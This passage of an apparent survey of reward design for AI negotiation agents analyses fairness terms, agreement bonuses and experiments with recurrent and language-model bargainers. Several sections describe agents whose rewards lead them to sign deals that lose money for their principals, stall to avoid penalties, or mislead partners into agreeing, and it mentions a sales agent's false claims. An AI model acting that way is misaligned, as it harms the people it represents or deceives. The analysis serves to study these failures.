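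The gap between the two payoffs is a poor reward on its own. It is zero for 7–7, but also for 3–3 and for no deal, so an agent trained only to shrink it could get a perfect score by never agreeing. Preferring the deal with the larger minimum payoff avoids this, but it ranks 8–7 and 7–7 equally because it ignores the better-off side's payoff.

The Nash product prefers 8–7 to 7–7 (56 to 49) and gives zero to any deal that leaves one side with nothing. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) also writes it as a sum of logarithms, which ranks deals the same way. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, that version needs a small minimum payoff for each side. According to results cited in *Differentiable Normative Guidance*, rational, selfish players who take turns making offers converge on the deal that maximizes the product.

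Maximizing the product and maximizing the minimum can also respond differently to a new option. Suppose 5–5 is the only possible deal and then 4–8 becomes possible. The product rises from 25 to 32, so a rule that maximizes it switches to 4–8, and the first player loses a point because the options improved. A rule that maximizes the minimum stays at 5–5. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) lists strong monotonicity, the property that more surplus should never hurt anyone, among the conditions a bargaining rule might satisfy.

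Fairness doesn't always reduce joint welfare. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a game with 3 books, 1 hat and 2 balls. Only the trained agent values the books (2 points each), only its partner values the hat (6 points), and each ball is worth 2 to both. If each side gets the items only it values, the agent and partner can split the balls to get 10–6, 8–8 or 6–10. All three deals total 16, so joint welfare doesn't distinguish between them, but 8–8 scores best on all four fairness measures.

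Without such training, current language models seldom reach deals that are both efficient and even. *From Chats to Markets* scales the payoffs so that the best possible total is 1, and counts a deal as fair if the product of the two payoffs is at least 0.20. On the frontier, this allows splits up to about 72–28. Claude reached the frontier more often than GPT-5.4, but each reached a fair and efficient deal in only about 8% of tasks.

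### How the Fehr–Schmidt formula behaves

The formula for player i, who is bargaining with player j, is

U = x_i − a·max(0, x_j − x_i) − b·max(0, x_i − x_j)

where x_i and x_j are the two payoffs, a is the penalty per point for being behind and b is the penalty per point for being ahead. In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it to describe how people behave in experiments. They assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (b ≤ a), and that b is at least 0 and below 1, since a person with b = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead.

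Only one penalty applies at a time, so we can rewrite the formula as two weighted sums like those in the previous section:

U = (1 − b)x_i + b·x_j when the agent is ahead

U = (1 + a)x_i − a·x_j when the agent is behind

With a = b = 0.75, an agent that is ahead puts three times as much weight on its partner's points as on its own. Once it falls behind, the weight on its partner's points becomes negative, at −0.43 relative to its own. A fixed β of 3 would lead Alice to give Bob everything he values, for a 2–10 deal. Under the Fehr–Schmidt reward, she stops conceding at 8–7, because one more concession would put her behind.

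The penalty for being behind can waste points. Bob gets 7 points from both 8–7 and 7–7, but his reward is 6.25 for the first and 7 for the second. For any a above zero, his reward is higher if he keeps a book that is worthless to him than if he gives it to Alice. Alice's reward is higher with 8–7, so two agents with the same fairness term would disagree about who should get the book.

An agent that is ahead gains from giving away a point only if b exceeds 0.5. It loses that point but narrows the gap by two, so its reward changes by −1 + 2b. In a 10-point split with b = 0.75, taking everything earns a reward of 2.5 and an even split earns 5. With b = 0.25, taking everything earns 7.5 and an even split still earns 5, so the agent does best by taking everything.

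An agent that is ahead gains by giving up an item worth v to itself and w to its partner if b is greater than v/(v + w), so the threshold is lower when the partner values the item more. Alice would gain by giving Bob the hat if b is above 0.22, or a ball if b is above 0.67. She would never gain by giving him a book, which is worth nothing to him, since b would have to exceed 1.

The penalty for being behind also protects the agent from bad deals. If the partner offers it s points out of 10, its reward is s − a(10 − 2s), which is at least zero when s ≥ 10a/(1 + 2a). With a = 0.75, the agent needs at least 3 points. Signing for 2 points would give it a reward of −2.5, so it does better by walking away, whereas an agent rewarded for joint welfare would sign even for 0 points.

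In practice this protection is weaker, because Fehr and Schmidt assume that players know everyone's payoff from each outcome, while in Deal or No Deal each player sees only its own values. A training program can calculate the full reward once a game ends, but during bargaining the agent has to guess from the conversation whether it is behind.

The formula's ranking of deals depends on the scale of the points, unlike the ranking by Nash product. If we triple Bob's points again, Alice's best deal is to keep the books, the hat and one ball, leaving Bob two balls. That deal is 6–6 on the new scale but 6–2 on the original one.

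### What people refuse

Economists often measure these preferences with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If people cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer almost nothing.

People don't play this way. Fehr and Schmidt pooled studies from several countries and found that 71% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money, while only 3.8% offered less than 20%. Responders often refused low offers. Large sums made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment, the stake equalled three months' income for the participants, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

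Fehr and Schmidt assumed from these studies that about 10% of people have an a of 4 and refuse anything below 44%, another 30% have an a of 1 and refuse less than a third, and a further 30% have an a of 0.5 and refuse less than a quarter. An agent with a = 0.75 falls between the last two groups, so about 40% of people would be more demanding than the agent.

Estimates for the average person are lower. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. Someone with those values would reject an offer of less than 2.4 points out of 10. When ahead, they would give up an item only if the other side valued it about twice as much. An agent with b = 0.75 is much more generous and would give away points one for one when ahead.

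*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the value of a for language models from the smallest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. A model whose smallest such offer was 3 out of 10 would have an a of 0.75. The paper gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for a and 0.2 to 0.3 for b, so it also puts b well below 0.5.

The ultimatum game doesn't determine these numbers precisely. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, points out that an equal offer shows only that the proposer's b is at least 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt set it to 0.6 for the 40% of people who made such offers. They then used their values to predict that when five responders compete for one offer, the responders would settle for almost nothing in 83% of groups, close to the 80% they reported from an experiment. Shaked calculates that a b of 0.84, which fits the ultimatum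 data equally well, would predict only 50%.

A responder can't enforce fairness by refusing a low offer if another responder will take it, and Fehr and Schmidt show that even very fair-minded players may then accept almost nothing. The protection the a-term gives a negotiation agent therefore depends on its partner having no one else to deal with.

### Six agents and 583 conversations

Chawla and colleagues were the first to use Fehr–Schmidt utility as the reward for a bargaining agent trained this way. They wanted to fix a problem Lewis and colleagues had encountered, where agents trained against an agreeable frozen partner demanded too much of people.

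In one example, two copies of the standard agent, Alice and Bob, negotiated over 1 book, 2 hats and 2 balls. Alice valued the hats most and Bob valued the balls most. Giving each their favourites would have earned them 6 points apiece and left over a book worth 2 points to either of them. Instead, they kept repeating their demands until they ran out of turns, and both scored zero.

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies: changing the reward and changing the partner that the agent practised against. Their "selfish" agents had the own-utility reward (a = b = 0), and their "fair" agents had a = b = 0.75.

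They started with a network that imitated human conversations and trained one selfish and one fair agent against a frozen copy of it. They then trained four more agents, using each reward against a frozen copy of each of the first two agents. Each of the six agents was trained over nearly 16,000 conversations. If a conversation reached 20 messages, both sides got zero, so an agent could now lose its whole reward if its partner kept refusing to agree.

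They tested the agents against people recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone lived in the United States, spoke English as a first language and negotiated once. Participants earned about $2, plus a chance to win $10 that improved with their performance and effort. Each agent had between 90 and 103 conversations.

| Reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint points | Joint points in closed deals | Walkaways |
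|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 12.35 | 5.15% |
| Fair | fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 12.67 | 6.00% |
| Fair | selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 12.01 | 5.15% |
| Selfish | imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 12.82 | 19.79% |
| Selfish | fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 12.96 | 24.44% |
| Selfish | selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 13.39 | 9.71% |

The fair agents lost only 5% to 6% of deals, whichever partner they had trained against. For the selfish agents, the partner mattered a lot. They lost 9.7% of deals when trained against another selfish agent, 19.8% when trained against the imitator, as in the 2017 recipe, and 24.4% when trained against a fair partner.

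The formula may explain why the fair agents were less sensitive. Suppose a partner accepts any split of 10 points. As the agent's demand rises from 5 to 10, the own-utility reward also rises from 5 to 10, so the agent learns to demand everything. The fair reward falls from 5 to 2.5 over the same range, which gives the agent a reason to moderate its demands even if the partner never refuses.

The 2017 version of this agent failed to reach a deal with people 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% here. Chawla and colleagues corrected mismatched records by hand, which probably explains part of the drop, but they also recruited from a different website.

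### What the agents earned

The agents' own scores ranged from 5.20 to 6.04, and Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences between them. The reward made a clearer difference to the people. They averaged 5.73 points with the fair agents and 5.16 with the selfish ones, and joint points averaged 11.67 and 10.72. (In both cases the difference was statistically significant.)

Excluding walkaways, the selfish agents earned more for themselves, 6.79 points versus 6.28, but they reached fewer deals, which canceled the gain. Agents in earlier experiments showed the same tradeoff.

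The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner avoided most of this drawback, and Chawla and colleagues single it out as the best of the six. It had the highest joint score (12.09), and people scored more with it than with any other agent. But the best fair agent had a joint score of 11.91, and with standard errors of 0.48 and 0.43, the gap of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. The selfish agent also had 10 walkaways in 103 conversations, while each of the fair agents had 5 or 6 in about 100. Its lead was larger in the deals that closed, where its joint score was 13.39, against 12.01 to 12.67 for the fair agents.

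The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the training partner can fix much of what a fairness term fixes, but much weaker evidence that a selfish agent trained with the right partner does better than a fair one.

### Points that the fair agents wasted

Chawla and colleagues print sample conversations, including three with the fair agents. In all three, the two sides together scored fewer points than they could have, because one ended up with items that were worth nothing to it and 4 points to the other.

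In one, there were 2 books, 3 hats and 1 ball. The ball was worth 7 to the agent and the books were worth nothing, while the person valued the books and hats at 2 each. The agent asked for the ball and the books, and the person took the hats. They scored 7–6, but would have scored 7–10 if the agent had given the person the books. This is the same kind of waste as with Bob's book. The agent's Fehr–Schmidt reward is 6.25 for 7–6 and 4.75 for 7–10, so its training would have discouraged the more generous deal.

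The agent failed in a different way in another conversation. The person offered a split worth 4 to the agent and 8 to themselves, and the agent immediately accepted. The person's share included two books that were worth nothing to them and 2 points each to the agent, so giving the agent the books would have made the split 8–8. The agent's reward was 1 for 4–8 and would have been 8 for 8–8. The reward therefore favored a counter-offer, and the agent accepted because it had not learned to bargain well enough.

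Holding out could gain or lose points for the selfish agents. In one conversation, the agent trained against a fair partner was negotiating for a book worth 8 points to it and a hat worth 2. The person offered it the book and asked for everything else. The agent kept asking for both items until the person left, so it lost a certain 8 points by trying to get 2 more.

The agent trained against a selfish partner also held out, but it kept moving towards a deal. In one conversation, hats were worth 2 points each to the agent and balls 1 each, while the person valued the balls at 3 each. The person offered all four hats, which would have given the agent 8 points and the person 10. The agent refused until the person added a ball, and they settled on 9 points for the agent and 7 for the person. The agent gained one point by holding out and the person lost three, so it was still claiming value at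 its partner's expense.

In the example that Chawla and colleagues present as a success, the person cared only about the single book, worth 10 points to them, and the agent gave it up after asking for it once. The agent scored 7 and the person scored 10. The person also got a hat that was worth one point to the agent and nothing to the person.

### Satisfaction, and agents against each other

After the negotiation, people rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, each on a five-point scale. They rated the fair agents significantly higher on both. Among the selfish agents, the one trained against a selfish partner was rated highest, almost as high as the fair agents.

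Chawla and colleagues attribute the satisfaction gap to the extra points that people earned with fair agents. Points can't be the full explanation, since people earned the most with the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner but did not give it the highest ratings. How the agents bargained probably mattered too. Conversations averaged 4.4 to 4.9 messages with fair agents and 6.3 to 8.7 with selfish ones.

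A questionnaire also sorted participants into those who tend to value other people's payoffs and those who mostly value their own. The agents did about equally well with both groups.

The researchers then had every pair of agents hold 388 conversations. Two of the selfish agents had trained against agreeable partners, one against the imitator and the other against the fair agent. These two tended to raise their own points by exploiting the fair agents' readiness to concede. When two such selfish agents met, they mostly deadlocked and scored very little. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner did well with everyone, and its partners did well too.

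The a-term could protect the fair agents only from quite lopsided deals, because the reward turns negative only when an agent ends up far behind its partner. With a = 0.75, an agent still gains from signing as long as it gets at least 43% of what its partner gets, so a 4–8 split is better than no deal. The agents also could not see their partners' values, so they may have misjudged how far behind they were.

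### The "invisible hand" reading

The best agent in Chawla and colleagues' study was not rewarded for its partner's points, yet its partners earned more than those of any other agent. The researchers compare this agent to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests can end up benefiting everyone.

Three agents in the experiment had the same selfish reward, however, and two of them were the worst for their partners. The third differed because it practised against a partner that held out. Being greedy often earned it nothing, so it learned to make concessions. We would not expect the same from an agent whose partners can't realistically refuse, or from one that can easily find another partner. A fairness term gives the agent a reason to leave something for the other side in these cases too, although the experiment didn't test them.

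The choice of training partner also matters. With the selfish reward, a "fair" partner produced the worst results, while with the fair reward, results were similar for all three partners. Chawla and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of several partners by training one agent against a variety of personalities, but the training became unstable.

Neither result may generalize far. The agents were small recurrent networks, which read a conversation one word at a time, and their messages averaged five to seven words. Each combination of reward and partner had only one trained agent, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. All the negotiations took place in Deal or No Deal, whose common point scale suits the Fehr–Schmidt formula particularly well.

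Chawla and colleagues also tested only one fairness setting, with b more than twice the human average that Nunnari and Pozzi estimate. A lower b of around 0.3 would still reward Alice for giving up the hat, which is worth far more to Bob, but not for giving up one point to give Bob one point. It might keep some of the reduction in walkaways and let the agent bargain harder. Lowering a would reduce the waste in the 8–7 example but make the agent easier to exploit.

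### Fairness with language models

No study appears to have repeated the six-agent comparison with language models and human partners. The closest follow-up is by Shea and Yu, who based a reward on the larger minimum.

Their agent sells a used car. The lowest price it can accept is $12,500, and the buyer can pay up to $13,500. The fair price, which makes the smaller of the two sides' gains as large as possible, is therefore $13,000. Neither side knows the other's limit. GPT-3.5 suggests five possible offers, a second network estimates how good each would be, and a search procedure looks ahead and picks one. GPT-3.5 then puts the offer into words. Only the second network learns, by playing against itself.

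Its reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains if the agent gets at least its fair share, and the negative of that amount if it gets less. Shea and Yu measure gains relative to a no-deal payoff of $100, because people often prefer no deal to a tiny profit. A sale at $13,000 therefore scores 400 and one at $13,300 scores 100. Oddly, the formula as printed penalizes a sale just below the fair price more than a much worse one. A sale at $12,900 scores −300, but one at $12,600 scores 0.

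The agent did end up near the middle. In 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4 buyer, its average price was $13,062, and the gap between the two sides' payoffs averaged 12% of the $1,000 at stake. With GPT-4 as the seller, the gap averaged 57%. Thirty people then bargained with both sellers:

| Seller | Average price | Average payoff gap | Negotiating quality (1–5) | Human-likeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
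| GPT-4 | $12,702 | 61% | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Shea and Yu's agent | $13,032 | 30% | 4.10 | 3.93 |

The difference in the payoff gap was significant, but the difference in price was not. Still, as the seller, GPT-4 captured about $200 of the $1,000 on average, and the fair agent captured about $530. GPT-4 was conceding too much, so aiming for an even split made the agent a tougher bargainer. For a model that concedes too easily, a fairness term can improve both fairness and the agent's own payoff.

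But these results don't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the search and the other parts of the system, and Shea and Yu did not train an agent on own points for comparison. They also removed conversations in which their software misread or miswrote a price, and those in which people walked away from a profitable deal. The walkaways they removed were all from the GPT-4 condition, so the results don't show how the reward affected the agreement rate. On its final turn, the agent offers to sell for $100 above its own limit, so a buyer who waits that long could keep $900 of the $1,000.

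*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, instead gives a language model no partner term. The agent earns the share of the available points it wins, but gets a penalty if that share is below a set threshold, and earns zero if there is no deal. The threshold serves much the same purpose as the a-term, but doesn't depend on what the partner gets. Compared with a reward for own points without the threshold, the agent's average share in Deal or No Deal rose from 0.55 to 0.70, its agreement rate fell from 90% to 78%, and the measured Pareto efficiency of its deals rose from 0.29 to 0.50.

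This fits the claim of Chawla and colleagues that a selfish agent can create value for both sides if its training teaches it that some deals aren't worth making. However, the agent negotiated only with language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would put up with its demands. The submission also overstates the results of Chawla and colleagues when it cites them for the finding that selfish agents outperform fair ones. In their experiment, the agents' own points did not differ significantly.

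Other recent work mostly keeps the own-utility reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter model on its own surplus and reports that the model earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4.

Some later work still trains agents against a frozen partner, and still has the problem that Chawla and colleagues identified. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the seller trains against a frozen buyer whose instructions say that any deal above its reservation value is better than no deal. A buyer that follows them has no reason to punish a lopsided offer, as many people in the ultimatum game would. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns that an agent trained against one fixed opponent may learn strategies that work only on that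 opponent, and leaves tests with people to future work.

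## Rewards for reaching an agreement

Many of the agents described so far lost points because their negotiations broke down. The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for closing a deal. The designer can add a fixed agreement bonus, k, to the reward when a deal closes, or subtract a fixed no-deal penalty, c, when one doesn't. The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* train with a no-deal penalty.

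Unlike a partner term, neither amount depends on the terms of the deal. Under joint welfare, Alice's reward rises from 8 to 15 when Bob gets the hat and she gets the books. With an own-utility reward and a bonus of 2, she earns 10 either way, so the bonus gives her no more reason to leave him anything. It only gives her a reason to want him to agree, and possibly to mislead him into agreeing.

### Which deals the agent will sign

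Suppose a deal is worth x to the agent and its reservation value is r. With a bonus, signing earns x + k and walking away earns r, so the agent signs when

x > r − k

If no deal is worth r to the agent, any positive bonus k for reaching an agreement makes it sign deals worth between r − k and r, which leave it worse off than no deal. A penalty c for failing to agree has the same effect. Signing a deal worth x earns the agent x and walking away earns r − c, so it signs when x > r − c. A bonus and a penalty of the same size give rewards that differ by the same constant in every outcome, so they rank all outcomes identically.

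*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, gives an example of a used laptop whose seller won't go below $900 and whose buyer won't go above $1,200. If we give the seller's agent a bonus worth $100 for reaching an agreement, it will accept anything above $800. A sale at $850 loses the seller $50 but earns the agent a reward of $50.

The bonus also changes how the agent bargains over profitable prices. Suppose the seller's agent can take a certain $1,050 or hold out for a 60% chance of $1,150. Without the bonus, the two are equally good, because $150 for certain equals 60% of $250. With the bonus, the sure deal earns $250 and holding out earns an average of $210 (60% of $350), so the agent accepts the $1,050. It bargains exactly as an agent without a bonus would if the seller's lowest acceptable price for the laptop were $800.

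Suppose instead that the buyer's limit is $850 and the seller's is $1,100, so no price suits both. If each agent gets a bonus of $150 for reaching an agreement, the buyer's agent will pay up to $1,000 and the seller's agent will accept as little as $950. If they sign at $975, each principal loses $125 and each agent earns $25. Two agents rewarded for joint welfare would not sign, because the deal lowers the total by $250. A partner term can also lead an agent to sign at a loss, as with the rice sold for $0.50, but with equal weights this happens only when the other side gains at least as much.

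In Deal or No Deal, no split is worth less than zero, so a bonus for agreeing cannot lead an agent to accept a deal worse than walking away. It can still make a bad deal worth accepting. If Bob is offered only two books that are worthless to him, he gets nothing whether he accepts or walks away, so any bonus makes him accept.

A failed negotiation can cause the principal losses that the points don't include, such as another week of advertising the laptop, and these belong in the reservation value. If the seller would give up $100 to avoid the extra week, the true limit is $800, and an own-utility reward with that limit gives the right behavior. Such losses are a reasonable argument for a bonus, but a single bonus for all principals would be too large for some and too small for others. Shea and Yu adjusted the reservation value in the opposite direction when they gave their car seller a no-deal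 payoff of $100, which works like a negative bonus.

### Losses that score zero

Many rewards cannot go below zero. If the designer scores any losing deal as zero, the agent gets the same reward for losing $50, losing $500 or walking away. It then has no reason to refuse a losing deal, and even a tiny bonus for reaching agreement is enough to make it accept all of them.

A reward can also depend on something other than the price or whether the two sides reach an agreement. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) had an agent haggle over items listed on the classified advertising website Craigslist. The agent learned to choose moves such as proposing, countering and agreeing, and a separate program turned each move into words. They tried three rewards: the agent's own utility, the fairness of the outcome to both sides, and the length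 of the conversation. Like an agreement bonus, the length reward does not depend on the price, but it encourages the agent to keep talking.

Bergemann and colleagues took 1,402 of their 2,332 products from the same Craigslist data. Their buyer and seller bargain over one item for at most ten rounds, and their software records binding offers separately from messages. In about 35% of their scenarios the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the right outcome is no deal. Two perfect negotiators would therefore agree about 65% of the time.

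Even without a bonus, general-purpose models sometimes sign when no profitable deal exists. In a tournament among five models released in 2025, GPT-4.1 as the seller signed at a loss in 11.5% of such cases when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 9.5%. The o3 sellers never did.

Conceding readily also didn't help models reach agreement when a profitable deal was available. Among the buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, captured the smallest share of the gain (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%). The o3 buyers conceded slowest, captured 47.2% of the gain and closed 98.0% of deals. The five models compared differ in many ways, so these results don't show that conceding caused the failures.

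### A reward that did not distinguish walking away from losing

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. In the first stage the models imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had played against itself. In the second they trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen partner, GPT-4.1, with the reward

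R = 0.5·R_parsing + 0.5·R_execution + 0.5·R_constraints + R_utility

Each of the four components lies between 0 and 1. The first two measure how many of the agent's messages contain valid commands and how many of those commands run. The third checks whether the agent accepted an offer worse than one it had rejected, or proposed terms worse than ones the other side had turned down. Despite its name, it doesn't check the agent's price limit. The last component is the agent's share of the available gain, which is zero for a walkaway or a deal at a loss.

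Suppose the laptop buyer, whose limit is $850, meets a seller who wants $1,100. If the buyer's agent writes valid commands and stays consistent, it gets a reward of 1.5 whether it leaves without a deal or pays $1,100 and loses $250. The paper's definition of the game gives a deal beyond the limit a utility of minus infinity, but the training reward leaves out this penalty.

The training algorithm made the tie between walking away and signing at a loss matter more. The model negotiated each scenario eight times, and the algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. When no profitable deal existed, both outcomes had the same utility component, so any difference in their scores came from the other three components.

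The table shows results against GPT-4.1 when a profitable deal existed. Each cell lists the results for the untrained model, the model after imitation, and the model after reinforcement learning, in that order. The last column is the product of the first two and approximates the agent's average share over all negotiations.

| Model and role | Agreement rate | Share of the gain in closed deals | Average share overall |
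|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70.0% → 86.3% → 69.8% | 22.4% → 40.8% → 20.4% | 15.7% → 35.2% → 14.2% |
| 8B seller | 80.0% → 70.3% → 78.3% | 32.5% → 60.6% → 31.7% | 26.0% → 42.5% → 24.8% |
| 14B buyer | 97.3% → 71.8% → 95.5% | 23.3% → 44.8% → 22.0% | 22.7% → 32.1% → 21.0% |
| 14B seller | 97.3% → 49.3% → 99.0% | 39.4% → 58.0% → 40.2% | 38.3% → 28.6% → 39.8% |

Imitation made most of the agents pickier, so they closed fewer deals but got much more from each. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of this change. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, a model they had never trained against.

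Reinforcement learning with this reward also undid the restraint that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had learned from imitation in hopeless negotiations. As a seller, it signed at a loss in 4.0% of these negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% after reinforcement learning. With o3-mini the rates were 4.0%, 0.25% and 6.5%. The larger Qwen3-14B, trained with the same reward, stayed at or below 0.25% as a seller throughout.

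Bergemann and colleagues think the second stage taught the models to close deals because the reward can include a positive utility component for closing but never for walking away.

The last column of the table fits this explanation only for the 14B seller. After imitation, that agent got 58% of the gain in half of its negotiations, and it later earned more by taking 40% in nearly all of them. An agent rewarded for its own share should make that change. For the other three, reinforcement learning lowered the average share by 11 to 21 percentage points, so the utility component cannot have pulled them away from holding out. The 8B buyer also closed fewer deals after the second stage, which is hard to reconcile with a bias toward closing.

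The consistency component may be part of the explanation. An agent that accepts the first offer cannot fail either check, while one that rejects offers and makes new proposals can fail both. Failing one check lowers the reward by 0.25, which is more than any of those three agents lost in average share. Quick agreement would then protect the other rewards. Alternatively, the training may have gone badly, since it covered one partner and at most 200 steps.

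No one has tested either explanation in a run with a different reward. The researchers propose adding a penalty for deals beyond the price limit, using a wider range of training partners, and teaching the limit before rewarding a larger share. The penalty would at least break the tie between signing and leaving. If the buyer in the example lost 1 point for paying $1,100, its reward would be 0.5 for signing and 1.5 for leaving.

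### Models that agree too readily before training

Hua and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-4B often treated reaching an agreement as valuable in itself. In one Craigslist negotiation, the item was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and ended up paying the full $275, which earned nothing. After training, it offered $150 and then $165, refused $250 and bought at $190.

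The researchers had never given the untrained model an explicit bonus for agreement. They attribute its tendency to agree to the way developers train general assistants, which favors agreeableness and consensus. Such a model bargains as if it had a positive k, although nobody set one.

Their remedy was a reward that depends only on the final outcome, with no bonus for reaching an agreement. Its effect on the agreement rate varied by task. The rate fell most clearly in a calendar task, where the agent arranges a meeting for its principal with someone who prefers the opposite times. The agent earns 1 for the principal's best available slot and 0 for the worst slot or for no meeting.

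| Calendar outcome | Before calendar training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduled | 92% | 74% |
| Principal's best slot | 16% | 38% |
| Score of zero | 63% | 35% |

Before this training, at most 8 points of the 63% came from failing to meet, so in at least 55% of games the agent had scheduled the worst slot for its principal. Afterwards the corresponding figure is 9%. (The "before" model is a stand-in that had already trained on a price-bargaining task. It scored 0.27 on the calendar task, close to the original model's 0.30.)

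Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the principal needs the meeting. The average score rose from about 0.27 to 0.54, while the share of games that ended in a scheduled meeting fell by 18 percentage points. On those figures, a principal would prefer the old agent only if having any meeting at all were worth about one and a half times the difference between the best slot and the worst. That seems unlikely for a routine meeting, but it could be true of a job interview or a medical appointment. Hua and colleagues score no meeting as zero, which is an assumption about the principal that a designer would have to check.

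In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, the outcome-only reward raised the agreement rate even though the agents rejected more offers. Explicit rejections rose from 0–3% of the agents' actions to about 14% in Deal or No Deal and 20% in a game about employment contracts.

Their marketplace task is the closest comparison with the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues. The trained agent is a buyer whose reward is its share of the gain, or zero if it walks away or pays above its limit. Walking away and overpaying are again tied, yet training made the buyer much firmer. Its opening offer fell from 96% to 36% of its limit, and its average score rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

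Several differences could explain this. Every marketplace scenario contained a profitable deal, so the buyer never practised a negotiation it should have left, and we can learn little from its training about whether it would leave one. Its reward also did not cover valid commands or consistency. The tie seems to do little damage when the agent can always find a good deal, which makes it a less convincing explanation for the lost firmness of the Qwen3-8B and 14B agents.

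The two studies also found different effects of imitation, because agents pick up the firmness of the examples they imitate. The Qwen models learned to hold out by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which had instructions to open with aggressive offers. In the campsite game CaSiNo, Hua and colleagues found that imitation raised the share of games in which the agent gave away too much from 17.3% to 29.4%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 13.6%.

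### Agreement rate and points in the campsite game

Bansal, Breisch and Nguyen (2026), in *Creating Smart Business Negotiations Bots*, a capstone project at Arizona State University, used an explicit no-deal penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on CaSiNo, first by imitating human conversations, then by reinforcement learning on those conversations, and finally against a frozen copy of itself. The reward combined scores for valid formatting, message length, negotiating talk and the quality of the reasoning with a points component:

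- For proposing or accepting a split, the agent earns 2 × (its points ÷ the maximum) − 0.5.
- For walking away, it earns −1.
- For any other action, it earns 0.

Accepting a split worth nothing therefore earns −0.5, half a point more than walking away. CaSiNo has no splits worth less than zero, so in this setup the penalty cannot lead the agent to accept a deal at a loss. But if a principal had a good offer elsewhere, the agent would ignore it, because even the worst split scores higher than leaving.

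The component has two further effects that a designer might not expect. Talking until the 18 turns run out avoids the −1 penalty, so an agent avoiding a deal does better by stalling than by leaving. The agent also earns points for a proposal as soon as it makes one, whether or not the other side accepts. Demanding everything earns 1.5 and accepting half earns 0.5, which pushes the agent to ask for more.

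Bansal and colleagues tested four versions of the model in 200 negotiations each. The opponent was always the imitation-trained model, instructed to play one of four personalities. The hardest personality was "uncompromising" and insisted on its favorite items.

| Version | Agreement rate, all opponents | Points, all opponents | Agreement rate, uncompromising | Points, uncompromising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
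| Untrained | 91.5% | 17.59 | 76.0% | 18.13 |
| Imitation | 90.5% | 17.23 | 67.3% | 17.26 |
| Reinforcement learning on human conversations | 91.5% | 17.19 | 75.9% | 15.88 |
| Reinforcement learning against a frozen copy | 93.0% | 17.90 | 79.7% | 17.51 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that agreement rate and utility are separate objectives, and that one can change without the other. Against the uncompromising opponent, the untrained model and the one trained on human conversations reached agreement at almost exactly the same rate, but the trained one scored 2.25 points lower. They suggest that training on conversations between people who usually reached agreement taught the model to accommodate hard bargainers.

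The evidence for any one of these differences is weak. The overall gain from 91.5% to 93.0% is three more deals out of 200. Each personality appeared in only about 50 negotiations per model, so the 12-point gap between 67.3% and 79.7% is about six deals.

Bansal and colleagues also don't say whether the points averages include failed negotiations, and the answer changes the ranking. If they do, the untrained model did best against the uncompromising opponent, with 18.13. If they cover only closed deals, we have to multiply by the agreement rate, and the model trained against a frozen copy comes out slightly ahead, with 14.0 to 13.8. (They give the maximum score as 15 instead of 36, which cannot be right for averages of 17 to 18.)

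The points component had the largest weight in the last stage of training, but it did not trend upward during it. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the frozen partner, which offered too little variety once the agent had found a reasonable way to deal with it.

### Success rates without terms

In some applications, researchers report only the agreement rate. In IB-RL, the car-sales experiment by Wang and colleagues, the 89.6% success rate counts every customer who agreed to further contact in at least one of three calls. The success rate per call could therefore be anywhere from about 30%, if each of those customers agreed once, to 89.6%, if each agreed all three times.

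It also gives no value to what the customer agreed to. A customer who wants a car and one who gives in to end the call count the same, and there is no price from which to calculate either side's gain. Wang and colleagues separately report the rate of false claims, which shows something about how the salesperson got its agreements. But they don't measure the share of the gain, as Bergemann and colleagues do, so a salesperson that wins more customers by persuading people who would be better off refusing would look like an improvement.

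## Rewards described in words and scored by a language model

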